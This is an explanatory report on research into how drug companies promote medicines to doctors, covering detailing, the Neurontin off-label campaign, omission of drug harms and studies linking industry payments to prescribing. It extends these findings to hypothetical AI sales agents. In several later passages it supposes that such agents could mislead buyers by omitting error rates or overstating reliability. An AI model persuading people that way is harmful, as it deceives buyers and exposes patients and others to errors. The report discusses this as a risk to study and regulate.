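# What drug-marketing research shows about sales persuasion and the adoption of unreliable AI

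## How drugs are sold to doctors, and why the comparison with AI is made

Drug companies promote prescription medicines mainly to doctors, because patients need a doctor's prescription to buy them. The companies send sales representatives to clinics and hospitals, hand out free samples, pay for meals and hire doctors to speak to other doctors. Since the 1970s, researchers have studied how this promotion affects prescribing. They have less often studied how it affects patients.

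A company can now instruct a conversational AI system to persuade people to choose or buy a product, which may itself be another AI system. This report calls the persuading system an AI sales agent. If sales visits have led doctors to prescribe drugs beyond what the evidence supports, AI sales agents might lead people and organisations to rely on AI systems more than the systems' reliability warrants. The measurements so far concern drugs, so extending them to AI is an inference, and its strength depends on how similar the two markets are.

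### Who sells, who chooses and who pays

In most purchases, one person chooses the product, pays for it and lives with the result. With prescription drugs, the doctor chooses, the patient takes the drug and bears its effects, and an insurer often pays much of the bill. Fugh-Berman, a physician who studies drug marketing, and Ahari, a former sales representative, explain in *Following the Script* (2007) that sales representatives therefore try to persuade the doctor, who controls access to the drug.

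The central tool is detailing, in which a company's sales representative visits a doctor to present a product. According to Fugh-Berman and Ahari, representatives memorised the names of people in doctors' family photographs, recorded hobbies and birthdays in a database, and fitted the pitch to the doctor's temperament. *Draining and Constraining Agency*, a chapter of the book *Ghost-Managed Medicine*, describes Ahari's method with sceptical doctors. He brought a journal article, pretended not to understand it and let the doctor explain it. He then asked the doctor to try the drug in new situations that followed from the doctor's own explanation.

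Companies supplement sales visits with industry payments, meaning money or anything else of value that a drug or device maker gives a clinician. The most common payment is a meal. Companies also pay respected doctors to present company material to colleagues over lunch or dinner. Free samples help representatives get in to see doctors and get doctors used to a drug. According to Fugh-Berman and Ahari, a patient who starts on a sample almost always leaves with a prescription for the same product.

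Drug companies use prescribing records to decide which doctors to target. In the mid-2000s the data firm IMS Health bought records covering about 70% of prescriptions filled in US community pharmacies. The records didn't name patients, but companies could identify the prescribing doctors through a database licensed from the American Medical Association. Companies then ranked doctors from one to ten by the number of prescriptions they wrote. Sales representatives focused on the doctors who prescribed the most and ignored those who prescribed the least, which suggests that their purpose was not purely educational.

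Some of these practices have changed. PhRMA, the US industry's trade association, adopted a voluntary *Code on Interactions with Health Care Professionals*, whose current version took effect in January 2022. It rules out theatre and sports tickets, and alcohol at speaker events. It still permits modest meals with a presentation, and fees for speaking and consulting.

### What companies spend

*Medical Marketing in the United States, 1997-2016* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2019) gives the fullest count of US spending. Companies spent $20.3 billion on marketing drugs to health professionals in 2016. The main items are below, with advertising to consumers for comparison.

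| Form of drug marketing, United States, 2016 | Spending |
|---|---|
| Free samples, mostly at suggested retail price | $13.5 billion |
| Sales visits, by more than 70,000 representatives | $5.6 billion |
| Direct payments to doctors and teaching hospitals | $979 million |
| – of which speaking at company events | $381 million |
| – of which food and drink | $164 million |
| Advertisements in medical journals | $119 million |
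| Advertising of prescription drugs to consumers | $6 billion |

These totals are rough. They value samples at retail price, which is more than the samples cost a company to make, and they leave out coupons, online promotion and the training of representatives. For 2004, the data firm IMS estimated US spending on drug promotion at $27.7 billion, while *The Cost of Pushing Pills* estimated it at $57.5 billion by combining two data sources and correcting for unmonitored promotion.

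Newer figures exist for parts of the total. Spending on television advertising alone passed $6 billion in 2024, according to IQVIA (2025), the successor to IMS Health. Payments to clinicians appear in Open Payments, a public US database created by a 2010 law and run by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). The CMS *Data Overview* lists $3.92 billion in payments unconnected with research for 2025, and CMS (2025) reported $3.33 billion for 2024. Those sums include royalties and payments from device makers, so they are not comparable with the $979 million in the table. Most individual payments are small. In 2019, drug and device companies bought doctors 9.4 million meals for $246 million, or about $26 a meal, according to *The Role of Information in Pharmaceutical Advertising* (Marquardt and Ryan, 2024). Most other countries publish no national data on promotional spending, according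 to *Medicines Information and the Regulation of the Promotion of Pharmaceuticals*, so most of the evidence is American.

### Does promotion inform or persuade?

Companies would not spend this much if it had no effect on sales. Schwartz and Woloshin cite a 2001 estimate that detailing returned two dollars for each dollar spent, and ten for new branded drugs. But sales would rise whether representatives taught doctors something true or merely won them over. Economists have long distinguished these two explanations, which Dave (2013) sets out in *Effects of Pharmaceutical Promotion*. If promotion informs, busy people learn from it that a product exists and whom it suits, which saves them searching and can help new products compete. If promotion persuades, it changes buyers' preferences and attaches them to a brand, so they care less about price.

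PhRMA's code describes representatives' visits as a source of scientific and clinical information that may improve care. Many doctors partly agree. In a survey of 2,608 practising physicians cited by Fugh-Berman and Ahari, 74% called representatives' information very or somewhat useful, though only 9% called it very accurate.

The best evidence that sales visits inform doctors comes from Crestor, a cholesterol drug that went on sale in 2003 with special cautions on its label for patients of Asian descent and older patients. Huang, Shum and Tan (2018), in *Is pharmaceutical detailing informative?*, reasoned that pure persuasion would raise prescribing for everyone, whereas a representative who passed on the cautions would shift it away from those two groups. They compared prescriptions by 2,400 US doctors before and after each doctor's first sales visit about Crestor, and found that doctors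 became less likely to prescribe it to the cautioned groups relative to their other patients. They call this a minimum requirement for visits to count as informative, and did not examine whether doctors heard everything they needed to prescribe well.

Marquardt and Ryan put a broader question: how much of the response to visits comes from learning? In their model a doctor's inclination to prescribe a drug is

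u = θD + μ − ψσ²

where D is 1 if a representative has visited and 0 if not. The term μ is the doctor's estimate of the drug's quality for the patient, σ² is the doctor's uncertainty about it, and ψ is the doctor's dislike of uncertainty. A visit that informs works through μ and σ². A visit that persuades works through θ, the direct pull of brand loyalty or prestige. If learning did most of the work, visits should move doctors most when they have little experience of the drug or underrate it, and companies should seek those doctors out.

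Data on eight heavily promoted new drugs, matched to US Medicare prescriptions from 2013 to 2019, showed the opposite. Doctors responded more to promotion if they already had more experience with a drug or already over-prescribed it compared with expert physicians who had similar patients. Companies were more likely to visit experienced prescribers for all eight drugs and over-prescribers for five of them. They also strongly favoured doctors they had visited before.

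The two studies are compatible. Huang and colleagues looked for one piece of information about one drug around its launch, and a representative can give a real warning during a visit that raises sales mostly by other means. Dave's review similarly finds that drug promotion both informs and persuades, but judges promotion to doctors to be primarily persuasive. Neither account settles whether patients benefit, because persuasion can also lead a doctor to prescribe a good drug. The systematic review *Information from Pharmaceutical Companies and the Quality, Quantity, and Cost of Physicians' Prescribing* found no evidence that company information improved prescribing overall, and some evidence that it raised costs and lowered quality. None of the studies it covered examined clinical outcomes.

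### The inverse benefit law

In *The Inverse Benefit Law*, Brody and Light (2011) proposed that the ratio of a drug's benefits to its harms tends to fall as companies market the drug more aggressively. In their account, a company's researchers find a good drug, and its marketers then extend its use to people it helps less. They do not accuse companies of setting out to sell bad drugs.

The sickest patients benefit most from a drug, but anyone who takes it can have side effects. If the severity of a condition follows a bell curve across the population, and doctors treat everyone more than two standard deviations above the average, they treat about 2.3% of people. If marketing lowers the threshold to one and a half, they treat about 6.7%, nearly three times as many. The added patients increase sales, but they have less to gain from the drug and roughly the same chance of harm.

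Brody and Light name six marketing strategies that move the threshold:

- Lowering the threshold for diagnosis. Expert guidelines reduced the blood sugar level that defines diabetes from 140 to 126 milligrams per decilitre. Of the people this newly classed as diabetic, 60% already met the usual treatment goal on another blood measure before taking any drug.
- Relying on surrogate endpoints, which are measurements such as cholesterol or bone density that stand in for outcomes such as heart attacks or fractures. A drug can improve the measurement without much improving the outcome.
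- Exaggerating safety. Companies sold newer antipsychotics as much safer than older ones, and doctors began giving them to patients with mild symptoms.
- Exaggerating efficacy. The painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) and its class relieved pain no better than older drugs and had an advantage only for patients at high risk of stomach bleeding, at most 3% to 5% of patients. At their peak these drugs made up 61% of prescriptions for anti-inflammatory painkillers.
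- Creating new diseases, such as "prediabetes", which turn people at mild risk into candidates for treatment.
- Encouraging off-label use, meaning use for a purpose the regulator has not approved. US authorities alleged that the maker of the antipsychotic quetiapine did this partly through ghostwritten articles and paid speakers.

The law is a proposed regularity, which Brody and Light offer as a "heuristic device" rather than a precise mathematical model. They allow exceptions, such as a campaign for measles vaccination or the promotion of a good drug that doctors underuse, though they think companies seldom find much profit in such cases.

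Policy & Medicine, a website that defends ties between doctors and industry, objected in *The Inverse Logic of the Pharmaceutical Inverse Benefit "Law"* that Brody and Light give no evidence of how often the six strategies occur or of actual harm to patients, and it called abuses extremely rare. The complaint about frequency is fair, because Brody and Light chose drugs that illustrate their argument and did not compare samples of heavily and lightly marketed drugs. But they do cite an estimate that rofecoxib caused up to 140,000 extra cases of serious coronary disease in the United States. The claim that abuses are extremely rare also fits poorly with the 103 legal settlements over unlawful promotion that Schwartz and Woloshin count between 1997 and 2016, with more than $11 billion in penalties.

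Later research has come closer to testing the inverse law. Greenway and Ross (2017), in *US drug marketing*, compared the 25 drugs that US companies promoted most to doctors with the 25 top sellers, and found that the promoted group included fewer drugs that were first in their class or an advance on it. On consumer advertising, *Therapeutic Value of Drugs Frequently Marketed Using Direct-to-Consumer Television Advertising* found that health agencies had rated only 20 of 73 heavily advertised drugs as having high therapeutic value. Within that set, however, median advertising spending over seven years was higher for the high-value drugs ($338 million) than for the low-value ones ($232 million), the opposite of what a strict inverse law would predict. Promotion and value might also run in opposite directions simply because a clearly superior drug needs less selling. These comparisons therefore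 give the law some support as a loose tendency, but are weak evidence about cause.

### Overuse, with a worked example

Brody and Light describe the harm as overuse. For both drugs and AI systems, this means use that the evidence of benefit or reliability does not justify. High use is not always overuse, because promotion can also correct underuse. A 2005 trial by Kravitz and colleagues, summarised by Schwartz and Woloshin, found both effects. Actors visited doctors posing as patients with either major depression or adjustment disorder, a milder reaction to stress. Some mentioned an advertisement for the antidepressant Paxil and asked about the drug, while others made no request. These requests raised antidepressant prescribing for major depression from 31% to 53%, which reduced underuse, and for adjustment disorder from 10% to 55%, which was overuse.

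An illustration with invented numbers shows how persuasion produces overuse of a tool that is right most of the time. Suppose a tool gains its user 1 unit when it is right and costs 9 units when it is wrong. With reliability p, the average result of each use is

p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9

so the tool pays only if p is above 90%. Its true reliability is 85%. A sales pitch raises the buyer's belief to 93%, at which the buyer expects to gain 0.3 per use. In fact each use loses 0.5 on average. Over 1,000 uses the buyer collects 850 units from correct results and loses 1,350 through the 150 errors.

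Overstating the tool's accuracy by eight percentage points is enough to do this damage, even if the pitch invents no benefit. The same arithmetic supports the informing account when the buyer underestimates the tool. If the tool were right 95% of the time and a wary buyer put it at 88%, an accurate pitch would persuade the buyer to use it, for an average gain of 0.5 units per use. Whether the tool is worth using also depends on the harm from errors, so the same system can be overused in one task and underused in another. If a mistake lost 3 units, the tool would be worthwhile above 75% accuracy, and using it at 85% would be sensible.

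### When the drug evidence should carry over to AI

Three conditions make drug marketing a plausible guide to the marketing of AI.

Buyers cannot easily check the quality of many drugs and some AI products. Dave, following the economists Darby and Karni, notes that buyers of some goods cannot judge them accurately even after using them. This is often true of drugs, because a patient may recover without the drug, and a doctor who sees a few heart attacks among many older patients cannot tell which ones a painkiller caused. A hospital that buys a diagnostic program has a similar problem, because it can learn the error rate only by checking many outputs against what later happened to patients. Where a buyer can test each result quickly and cheaply, an inflated belief about the product's quality should not last long.

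A drug company earns money on a prescription whether or not the patient improves. Similarly, a software company that charges by subscription or by volume is paid whether or not its product's answers are right. This gives both an incentive to oversell, which payment by results or liability for errors would weaken.

People other than the decision-maker bear much of the harm. Patients suffer the side effects of drugs that doctors choose, and they would suffer the errors of software that a hospital chooses. This condition can cause overuse even when the decision-maker holds no false belief. If the buyer in the worked example bore only 3 of the 9 units of harm from an error, the tool would look worthwhile to that buyer at its true reliability of 85%, and other people would bear the rest. The condition does not hold when someone picks an AI assistant for private use and is the only one harmed by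 its mistakes.

Whether an AI product meets these conditions has to be checked product by product, and the later cases, from drug promotion to clinical software and medical AI, test them. Even where all three hold, the means of persuasion differ. A human representative in primary care cost about $150,000 a year in the mid-2000s, according to Fugh-Berman and Ahari, which helps explain why companies ignored doctors who prescribed little. An AI sales agent could hold a tailored conversation with every potential buyer at a small fraction of that cost. But it cannot share a lunch or create the sense of obligation that gifts do, so the comparison with AI is weaker to the extent that drug visits work through gifts. Experiments with AI agents told to sell isolate the effect of conversation without gifts.

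## Sales visits for Neurontin: what representatives said and what doctors did next

Sales visits usually leave no public record of what the representative said. But a lawsuit over gabapentin, an epilepsy drug sold in the United States as Neurontin, made public forms on which doctors had noted the representative's main message at each visit and whether they expected to prescribe more. Researchers later collected similar reports on more than 300 drugs in Canada, France and the United States.

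### The campaign and the settlement

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Neurontin in December 1993 only as an addition to other drugs for people with epilepsy who have partial seizures. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other uses, but its maker may not promote these off-label uses. Chief Judge Lynch (2013), in *In re Neurontin Marketing and Sales Practices Litigation*, recounts that the drug's maker, Parke-Davis, at first expected $500 million in profits over the life of the patent. In 1995 it began planning to market the drug for other conditions. Sales passed $2 billion in 2003 alone, and the company's Neurontin team estimated that only about a tenth of that year's prescriptions were for approved uses.

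According to the US Department of Justice's *Warner-Lambert to Pay $430 Million* (2004), Warner-Lambert promoted Neurontin for bipolar disorder, pain, migraine, attention deficit disorder and several other conditions. It promoted the drug as a sole treatment for epilepsy after the FDA had rejected that use, and for bipolar disorder even though a study had found a placebo worked as well or better. Representatives brought up off-label uses without being asked, and "medical liaisons" presented themselves, often falsely, as scientific experts. The company also paid doctors to attend "consultants meetings", some of which included trips to Hawaii or the 1996 Olympics. It paid other doctors to let a representative sit in on patient visits and suggest Neurontin.

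To get the new uses approved, the company would have had to submit trials to the FDA. It decided not to apply, because approval would have helped cheap generic copies compete with a successor drug it was developing.

David Franklin worked for Parke-Davis as a medical liaison for about five months in 1996. That August he sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. In May 2004 Parke-Davis's parent company, Warner-Lambert, agreed to plead guilty to two criminal counts and pay $430 million. Of that, $240 million was a criminal fine, $152 million was for losses to Medicaid (the public insurance programme for people on low incomes), and $38 million was for harm to consumers and a programme to counter the effects of the marketing. Franklin received $24.64 million. Warner-Lambert admitted promoting unapproved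 uses but did not admit fraud. A jury found fraud six years later, in a civil case brought by the health insurer and provider Kaiser.

### What doctors wrote down after 116 visits

The most useful documents for studying sales visits came from Verispan, a market-research firm. It paid doctors around the country to fill in a short form after each visit, and drug companies typically bought the results. Lawyers in the Franklin case subpoenaed everything the firm held on gabapentin. Steinman, Harper and colleagues (2007) analysed 116 of these forms from 97 doctors in *Characteristics and Impact of Drug Detailing for Gabapentin*. Each form described a representative's visit with one to three doctors at work. On most forms, the doctor recorded the main message, rated the visit's informational value from one to five, and gave current and expected use of the drug as low, medium or high.

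Two-thirds of the visits lasted five minutes or less. Doctors gave 65% of the visits one of the top two ratings for informational value. The main message covered at least one off-label use in 38% of visits and only off-label uses in 23%. Representatives gave or promised free samples in 39%.

After 46% of visits, the doctor expected to prescribe or recommend gabapentin more, and no doctor expected to use it less. The 46% may understate the response, because 17 doctors already rated their use "high", the highest option.

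Doctors were about as likely to plan to prescribe more Neurontin after an off-label message as after an approved one. But they gave a high rating to 46% of the visits that covered only off-label uses, compared with about 70% of the others. That gap could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and the small sample could have hidden a real difference in intentions. If both results hold, doctors thought less of the purely off-label pitches but planned to act on them about as often.

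An off-label message can be true. As Steinman and colleagues note, later controlled trials found that gabapentin worked for nerve pain and for preventing migraine, and in 2002 the FDA approved it for the nerve pain that can follow shingles. Some doctors may have heard of a useful treatment before the medical journals reported it, which fits the argument that promotion informs doctors. But almost all the visits took place before those trials were published, so doctors had little evidence for telling good suggestions from bad ones. The trial court in the Kaiser case later found reliable evidence for using gabapentin to treat some kinds of nerve pain, but none for using it for bipolar disorder, for migraine or at high doses. The migraine finding conflicts with the trials that Steinman and colleagues cite.

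Doctors were more likely to plan to prescribe more Neurontin if they heard the pitch in a small group or had prescribed little or none of it before. The small-group result rests on only 11 visits. The second result looks like doctors learning about the drug, and it differs from Marquardt and Ryan's finding that promotion influenced experienced prescribers most. The form may explain part of the difference, since a doctor who started at "low" had more room to report an increase than one who started at "medium".

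The forms cannot show that the visits caused the intentions, because Steinman and colleagues had no comparison group of unvisited doctors and medical interest in gabapentin was growing anyway. Verispan's doctors may also have given answers they thought acceptable, and some may have raised the off-label uses themselves. At least 91 of the 116 visits took place in 1996, for reasons the researchers could not establish.

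The campaign's heavy emphasis on off-label uses may also have been unusual, as Steinman and colleagues acknowledge. But the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2009) later reported that two of them, Landefeld and Steinman, considered the deceptive campaign typical of the industry. They based this on one company's internal documents, which can show how that company worked but not how common its methods were. Both had served as unpaid expert witnesses, according to UCSF's *Drug Company Documents Now Web Reveal Hidden Marketing Campaign* (2006).

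### Whether intentions became prescriptions

In the Kaiser case, Kaiser's expert, the health economist Meredith Rosenthal, used national data on promotional spending and prescriptions to estimate the share of prescriptions that the fraudulent marketing had caused. Her estimates were 99.4% for bipolar disorder, 70% for nerve pain, 37.5% for high doses and 27.9% for migraine. Pfizer, which had bought Warner-Lambert in 2000, hired an expert who re-ran her analysis with different assumptions and found no statistically significant relationship, but he offered no estimate of his own. The trial court accepted Rosenthal's figures, and the appeals court upheld an award of $142 million.

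A result that disappears under different assumptions is less certain than a figure such as 99.4% implies. Rosenthal also treated all off-label promotion as fraudulent. Her spending data combined sales visits with journal advertisements and free samples, so her estimates cover the whole campaign and don't isolate the effect of what representatives said.

Pfizer stressed that no doctor had testified that the fraudulent marketing led them to prescribe Neurontin. Rosenthal answered that doctors are poor witnesses to this, since reluctance to admit influence and unconscious bias lead them to deny it. A survey described in *Medicines Information and the Regulation of the Promotion of Pharmaceuticals* supports her argument. Among US doctors in training, 61% believed that promotion did not affect them, but only 16% believed the same of their colleagues.

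Evidence on other drugs is consistent with Rosenthal's estimates. *Association between physicians' interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices* (Brax, Fadlallah and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 19 studies of sales visits, gifts and company-funded courses. In 15 of them, contact with companies was consistently associated with inappropriately increased prescribing, lower quality or higher costs. Most of the 19 compared doctors at a single point in time, so companies may have sought out doctors who already prescribed heavily. None of the studies measured what happened to patients.

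Off-label use of gabapentin also continued after the campaign ended. In *Gabapentin for Bipolar Disorder*, updated in 2025, Gupta describes the drug as one of the 20 most common medicines in the United States. She attributes many of its scientifically unsupported uses to decades of misleading marketing, though habit and a shortage of good alternatives could also sustain them.

### What representatives leave out

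The Neurontin forms recorded which uses a representative promoted, but little about harms. Mintzes, Lexchin and colleagues looked at harms directly in *Pharmaceutical Sales Representatives and Patient Safety*. They recruited random samples of primary care doctors in Vancouver, Montreal, Sacramento and Toulouse who already saw sales representatives. Between May 2009 and June 2010, 255 doctors reported on 1,692 promotions, each covering one drug, in questionnaires they filled in straight after each visit.

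The researchers set a low bar, which they called "minimally adequate safety information". To meet it, a representative had to mention at least

- one approved use,
- one common side effect,
- one serious side effect, and
- one contraindication, meaning a circumstance in which a patient should not take the drug.

To meet the standard, the representative also had to avoid promoting unapproved uses and making unqualified claims of safety. Only 1.7% of promotions did so, or about 29 of the 1,692. Representatives mentioned serious side effects in 5% to 6% of promotions, less often than any other required element, even though 45% of promotions were for drugs that carried the FDA's "black box" warning, its most prominent notice of serious risk.

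Doctors nevertheless rated the scientific information good or excellent in 901 promotions, or 54%. Only about 29 promotions met the standard, so at least 870 of those 901 must have fallen short. Doctors said they were ready to prescribe 64% of the time. As in the gabapentin study, the researchers recorded this stated intention but did not track whether doctors then prescribed the drug.

A quarter of the promotions concerned drugs the doctor had never prescribed, and representatives mentioned no harm in more than half of those, according to Therapeutics Initiative's *Is prescribing information from sales representatives balanced?* (2014). A representative could reasonably object that doctors already know the harms of familiar drugs. That would explain some of the omissions and some of the high ratings, but it is a weaker explanation when the drug is new to the doctor.

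Recordings of sales presentations make it unlikely that the whole pattern comes from doctors forgetting warnings they heard. *Medicines information provided by pharmaceutical representatives* (Othman, Vitry and colleagues, 2010) summarises two older studies that used audiotape. In 16 Australian presentations, representatives mentioned side effects in 27% and contraindications in none. In 13 presentations at US teaching hospitals, 11% of 106 statements were inaccurate, and every inaccurate statement favoured the promoted drug. A doctor who checked each statement would therefore have found few errors, but could still have come away with too favourable a view of the drug because of what the representative left out.

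Othman and colleagues collected 183 reports from 34 doctors in Australia and Malaysia about representatives' sales presentations. Representatives said what the drug was for in at least 90% of presentations in both countries, but mentioned side effects in only about 40%. When doctors asked about risks, representatives answered at least partly more than 90% of the time, so doctors often had to know what to ask. Representatives left out side effects this often even though they had agreed in writing to take part in the study and knew the doctors would report on them. The sample was small and self-selected. Only ten of the doctors were Australian, and three of those belonged to a group critical of drug promotion.

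Gifts do not seem to account for the omissions. In Toulouse, representatives gave samples for only 4% of promoted drugs and almost never brought food, yet they mentioned serious side effects as rarely as representatives elsewhere. An AI sales agent could therefore mislead by omission without offering gifts. A hospital that is told how often a diagnostic program is right, but not which patients it tends to get wrong, may overestimate the program's reliability even if everything it is told is true. Experiments could test whether AI agents also disparage competing products.

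### Rules on what representatives must say

All three countries in the Mintzes study already required promotion to cover harms as well as benefits. The US and French governments regulated promotion directly, while Canada left it largely to the industry. France had the strictest standards, and in 2005 it added a charter of ethics for sales visits. According to the French medical research institute Inserm, the charter sets out which practices are allowed and prohibited and what information a doctor must receive.

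| Place | Main regulator of sales visits | Promotions with any information on harm | Promotions with free samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vancouver and Montreal, Canada | Industry | 34% | 75% and 57% |
| Sacramento, United States | Government | 39% | 57% |
| Toulouse, France | Government, with the strictest standards | 61% | 4% |

The French result suggests that strict rules can change what representatives say. But representatives in Toulouse mentioned serious side effects, the most important information, no more often than those elsewhere, and Therapeutics Initiative adds that they made more unqualified claims of safety. A rule that requires some mention of harm may lead representatives to name only a minor side effect. Direct regulation by the US government made little visible difference compared with Canadian self-regulation.

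Toulouse cannot represent all of France, and French visits differed in other ways, such as the near absence of samples. It is also unclear whether the charter explains the French figure. For 15 years up to 2005, a network of French doctors reported on visits for the independent drug bulletin *La revue Prescrire*. Representatives mentioned contraindications, precautions, interactions and side effects in 9% to 35% of presentations, depending on the year. The 61% in Toulouse is not directly comparable, because it counts any mention of harm, while the earlier figures count particular kinds of warning.

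Enforcement is the weak point in all three countries. In a statement quoted in East Idaho News' *Study*, Mintzes said that "no one is monitoring these visits". Regulators rely mostly on complaints, and in Canada they receive few. Lexchin (2023) examined the record from 2012 to 2021 in *Complaints about Violations of Voluntary and Pharmaceutical Industry-Run Medicine Promotion Codes*. The main industry association received six complaints under its code, which covers sales representatives, in the years for which it published figures, and it upheld none. It received one complaint in 2015, when representatives made 3.72 million visits to Canadian doctors.

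Advertising material is easier to police than sales conversations. A separate Canadian board, which screens advertisements before companies use them, upheld 81 of 114 allegations over the same decade. Who judged the complaints may partly explain the difference, since industry members hold most of the seats on the association's complaints committee. But a regulator can also examine a brochure directly, while the only evidence of a conversation is two people's recollections.

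Competitors and doctors also have trouble complaining about what representatives say in sales visits. Competitors filed 40 of the 47 complaints under the two codes, but while they can get a rival's brochure, they don't hear what its representative tells a doctor. The doctor does hear it, but may not realise that anything is missing if the representative mentions only benefits. The high ratings in the Mintzes study suggest that this is common. An omission is harder to catch than a false statement, which the doctor can look up and challenge later.

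The Canadian association's fines are small as well, ranging from $25,000 to $100,000 in Canadian dollars, in an industry that spends close to $500 million a year promoting drugs to the country's doctors. The Neurontin settlement showed that US penalties can be far larger, but it came nearly eight years after Franklin filed suit. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers, increased its annual purchases of Neurontin from $287,000 in 1994 to $43.2 million in 2002.

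The US system also depended on an insider. A lawyer quoted in Ropes & Gray's *In Law360 Partners Discuss Anniversary of David Franklin v. Parke-Davis* (2024) believes that the settlement encouraged others to report off-label promotion. Insiders can expose an illegal sales plan because there are training materials and memos to show for it, but they are less likely to expose a representative who describes an approved use accurately and omits the risks.

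The Therapeutics Initiative proposes that regulators copy the French network and recruit doctors to report anonymously on visits. It also proposes sanctions for repeat offenders and corrections for doctors who were misled. Other critics would stop the visits altogether, as some hospitals have. In interviews for *Regulating Information or Allowing Deception?* (2016), North American regulators and industry officials were satisfied with existing arrangements and thought further intervention was unnecessary and unfeasible. Their French counterparts were more willing to extend the rules.

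AI sales agents would be easier to monitor, because a company can keep a transcript of every conversation. A regulator could then check whether an agent had disclosed a product's known error rate and untested uses, without relying on the buyer to notice an omission. But the seller would normally hold the transcripts, so a disclosure rule would work only if outsiders had a right to see them. Drug companies could routinely buy Verispan's reports on sales visits, but independent researchers saw the gabapentin forms only after a lawsuit and a subpoena.

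## Meals and prescriptions in Medicare: how much payments change what doctors prescribe

The Neurontin forms recorded what doctors expected to prescribe after a sales visit. Researchers now study what doctors actually prescribe by matching Open Payments records, which begin in August 2013, with prescription data from Medicare Part D. Part D is the drug coverage in Medicare, the US federal insurance programme for people over 65 and people with disabilities. Most of the payments are meals provided during sales visits, so a doctor with a recorded payment has usually also heard a sales pitch.

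### Companies choose which doctors to pay

Because representatives target heavy prescribers, a correlation between payments and prescribing doesn't show that payments increase prescribing. In *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D*, Carey, Lieber and Miller (2020) found that doctors whom a company would later pay already accounted for 9% more monthly spending than doctors who were never paid. A simple comparison of paid and unpaid doctors would wrongly attribute this existing difference to the payments.

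The kind of patients a doctor sees can create the same illusion. *Pharma Payments Might Influence MS Drug Prescriptions, Researchers Argue* describes a 2025 study of payments from makers of multiple sclerosis drugs to US neurologists. Neurologists who received a payment were 34% more likely to prescribe the company's drugs in the same year, but only 3% more likely four years later. The drop could mean that the influence wears off, but the researchers pointed out that neurologists with many multiple sclerosis patients also go to more of the conferences where they meet drug companies.

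The way companies choose which doctors to offer meals can also hide the effect of those meals on prescribing. Grennan, Myers and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch?*, studied cardiologists and two branded statins, which are cholesterol drugs. In the raw data, cardiologists who had accepted meals from a statin's maker prescribed slightly less of it than those who had not. The companies had favoured doctors who would otherwise have prescribed less of their drug than average. Once the researchers allowed for this, they found that meals increased prescribing.

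### Two reviews, eleven years apart

Mitchell, Trivedi and colleagues (2021), in *Are financial payments from the pharmaceutical industry associated with physician prescribing?*, searched for every study up to September 2020 that compared payments with prescribing. They found 36 studies containing 101 separate analyses. In 89 of the analyses, doctors who received payments prescribed more, and no study had only null results. But the reviewers judged 21 of the 36 studies to be at serious risk of bias, and none of the 36 assigned payments at random.

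The reviewers nevertheless concluded that payments probably cause some of the extra prescribing. Nine studies examined timing and found a pattern consistent with a causal effect. Another 25 found that prescribing rose with the amount of payment. The evidence on timing is more persuasive, because prescribing would also rise with payment if companies paid the most to the doctors who already prescribed the most. I.M. Matters' *Pharma payments associated with increased prescribing, systematic review finds* (2020) quotes the reviewers' view that payments may harm patients and that doctors should call for an end to them.

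*Information from Pharmaceutical Companies and the Quality, Quantity, and Cost*, a 2010 review, was more guarded and reached no definitive conclusion about how much company information changes prescribing. Of the 51 studies it found on how often doctors prescribed a drug, 38 linked company information to more prescribing and 13 found no link. Seven studies might have been averaged, but their results varied so much that the reviewers declined to publish an average. The reviewers also warned that cause might run in both directions, since doctors who prescribe a lot may attract more promotion. They still advised doctors to avoid company information until someone showed that it brought a net benefit.

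They also noticed a possible sign of publication bias. Among studies that reported a single analysis, 66% found a significant association, while studies that reported several analyses found one in 43% of those analyses. Researchers who ran one analysis and found no association may have been less likely to publish it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that publication bias could have affected their review too, in which case 89 out of 101 overstates how consistent the evidence is.

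The earlier of the two reviews covered sales visits, advertisements and sponsored meetings but not gifts, and its search ended in February 2008, before national payment data existed. The later review covered only payments. Researchers working after 2013 could see the date and value of almost every payment, which makes it easier to tell whether a change in prescribing came before or after a payment. But a count of positive studies doesn't show how much prescribing changed, and pooling studies doesn't remove a bias that most of them share.

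### The same doctor, before and after

Carey and colleagues addressed selection by following individual doctors over time. They linked nearly four million payments, worth almost $1 billion and covering 574 drugs, to monthly Part D prescriptions from 2013 to 2015. In an event study, they tracked each paid doctor's prescribing of a drug month by month for a year before and after the first recorded payment for that drug. They compared the changes with those among doctors who received no payment for the same drug, a method called difference-in-differences.

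To see how this deals with the head start, suppose, using invented numbers, that a doctor has 20 patients on a drug before a first company lunch and 23 afterwards, while unpaid doctors go from 10 patients to 12 on average. The paid doctor is 11 patients ahead after the lunch but was already 10 ahead before it. The paid doctor gained three patients and the unpaid doctors gained an average of two, so the estimated effect of the lunch is one extra patient.

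In simplified form, the researchers' equation is

y = a + b + βᵣ + controls + error

where y is the number of patients, the days of medicine supplied or the spending for one doctor, one drug and one month. The term a is that doctor's usual level of prescribing for that drug, which removes the head start. The term b is whatever changed the drug's prescribing among all doctors that month, such as a television campaign. For doctors who receive a payment, βᵣ is the extra prescribing r months after it (or before it, if r is negative), measured against the month just before the payment. The controls allow for payments from the makers of competing drugs.

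The method assumes that prescribing by paid and unpaid doctors would have followed parallel trends without the payments. This can't be observed directly, but it can be checked against the months before the first payment. If representatives had been picking doctors whose use of the drug was already rising, paid doctors' prescribing would have grown faster than unpaid doctors' during those months. Carey and colleagues found no such divergence in the preceding twelve months. The results could still mislead, because a doctor who has just become interested in a drug may both prescribe it more and be more willing to have lunch with its representative that month.

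After the first payment, prescribing rose by the following amounts.

| Monthly outcome per doctor and drug | Average | Increase in months 0–5 | Increase in months 6–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1.30 | 0.029 (2.2%) | 0.018 (1.4%) |
| Days of medicine supplied | 56 | 0.89 (1.6%) | 0.79 (1.4%) |
| Spending | $230 | $12 (5.3%) | $23 (10%) |

The later increases in patients and days supplied could be due to chance, but the increase in spending is clear in both periods. Spending rose by a larger percentage than the number of patients did because the effect came mainly from the more expensive drugs. The number of patients stayed higher for about nine months and then returned to its earlier level. This fits older findings that doctors forget advertising or that its influence fades.

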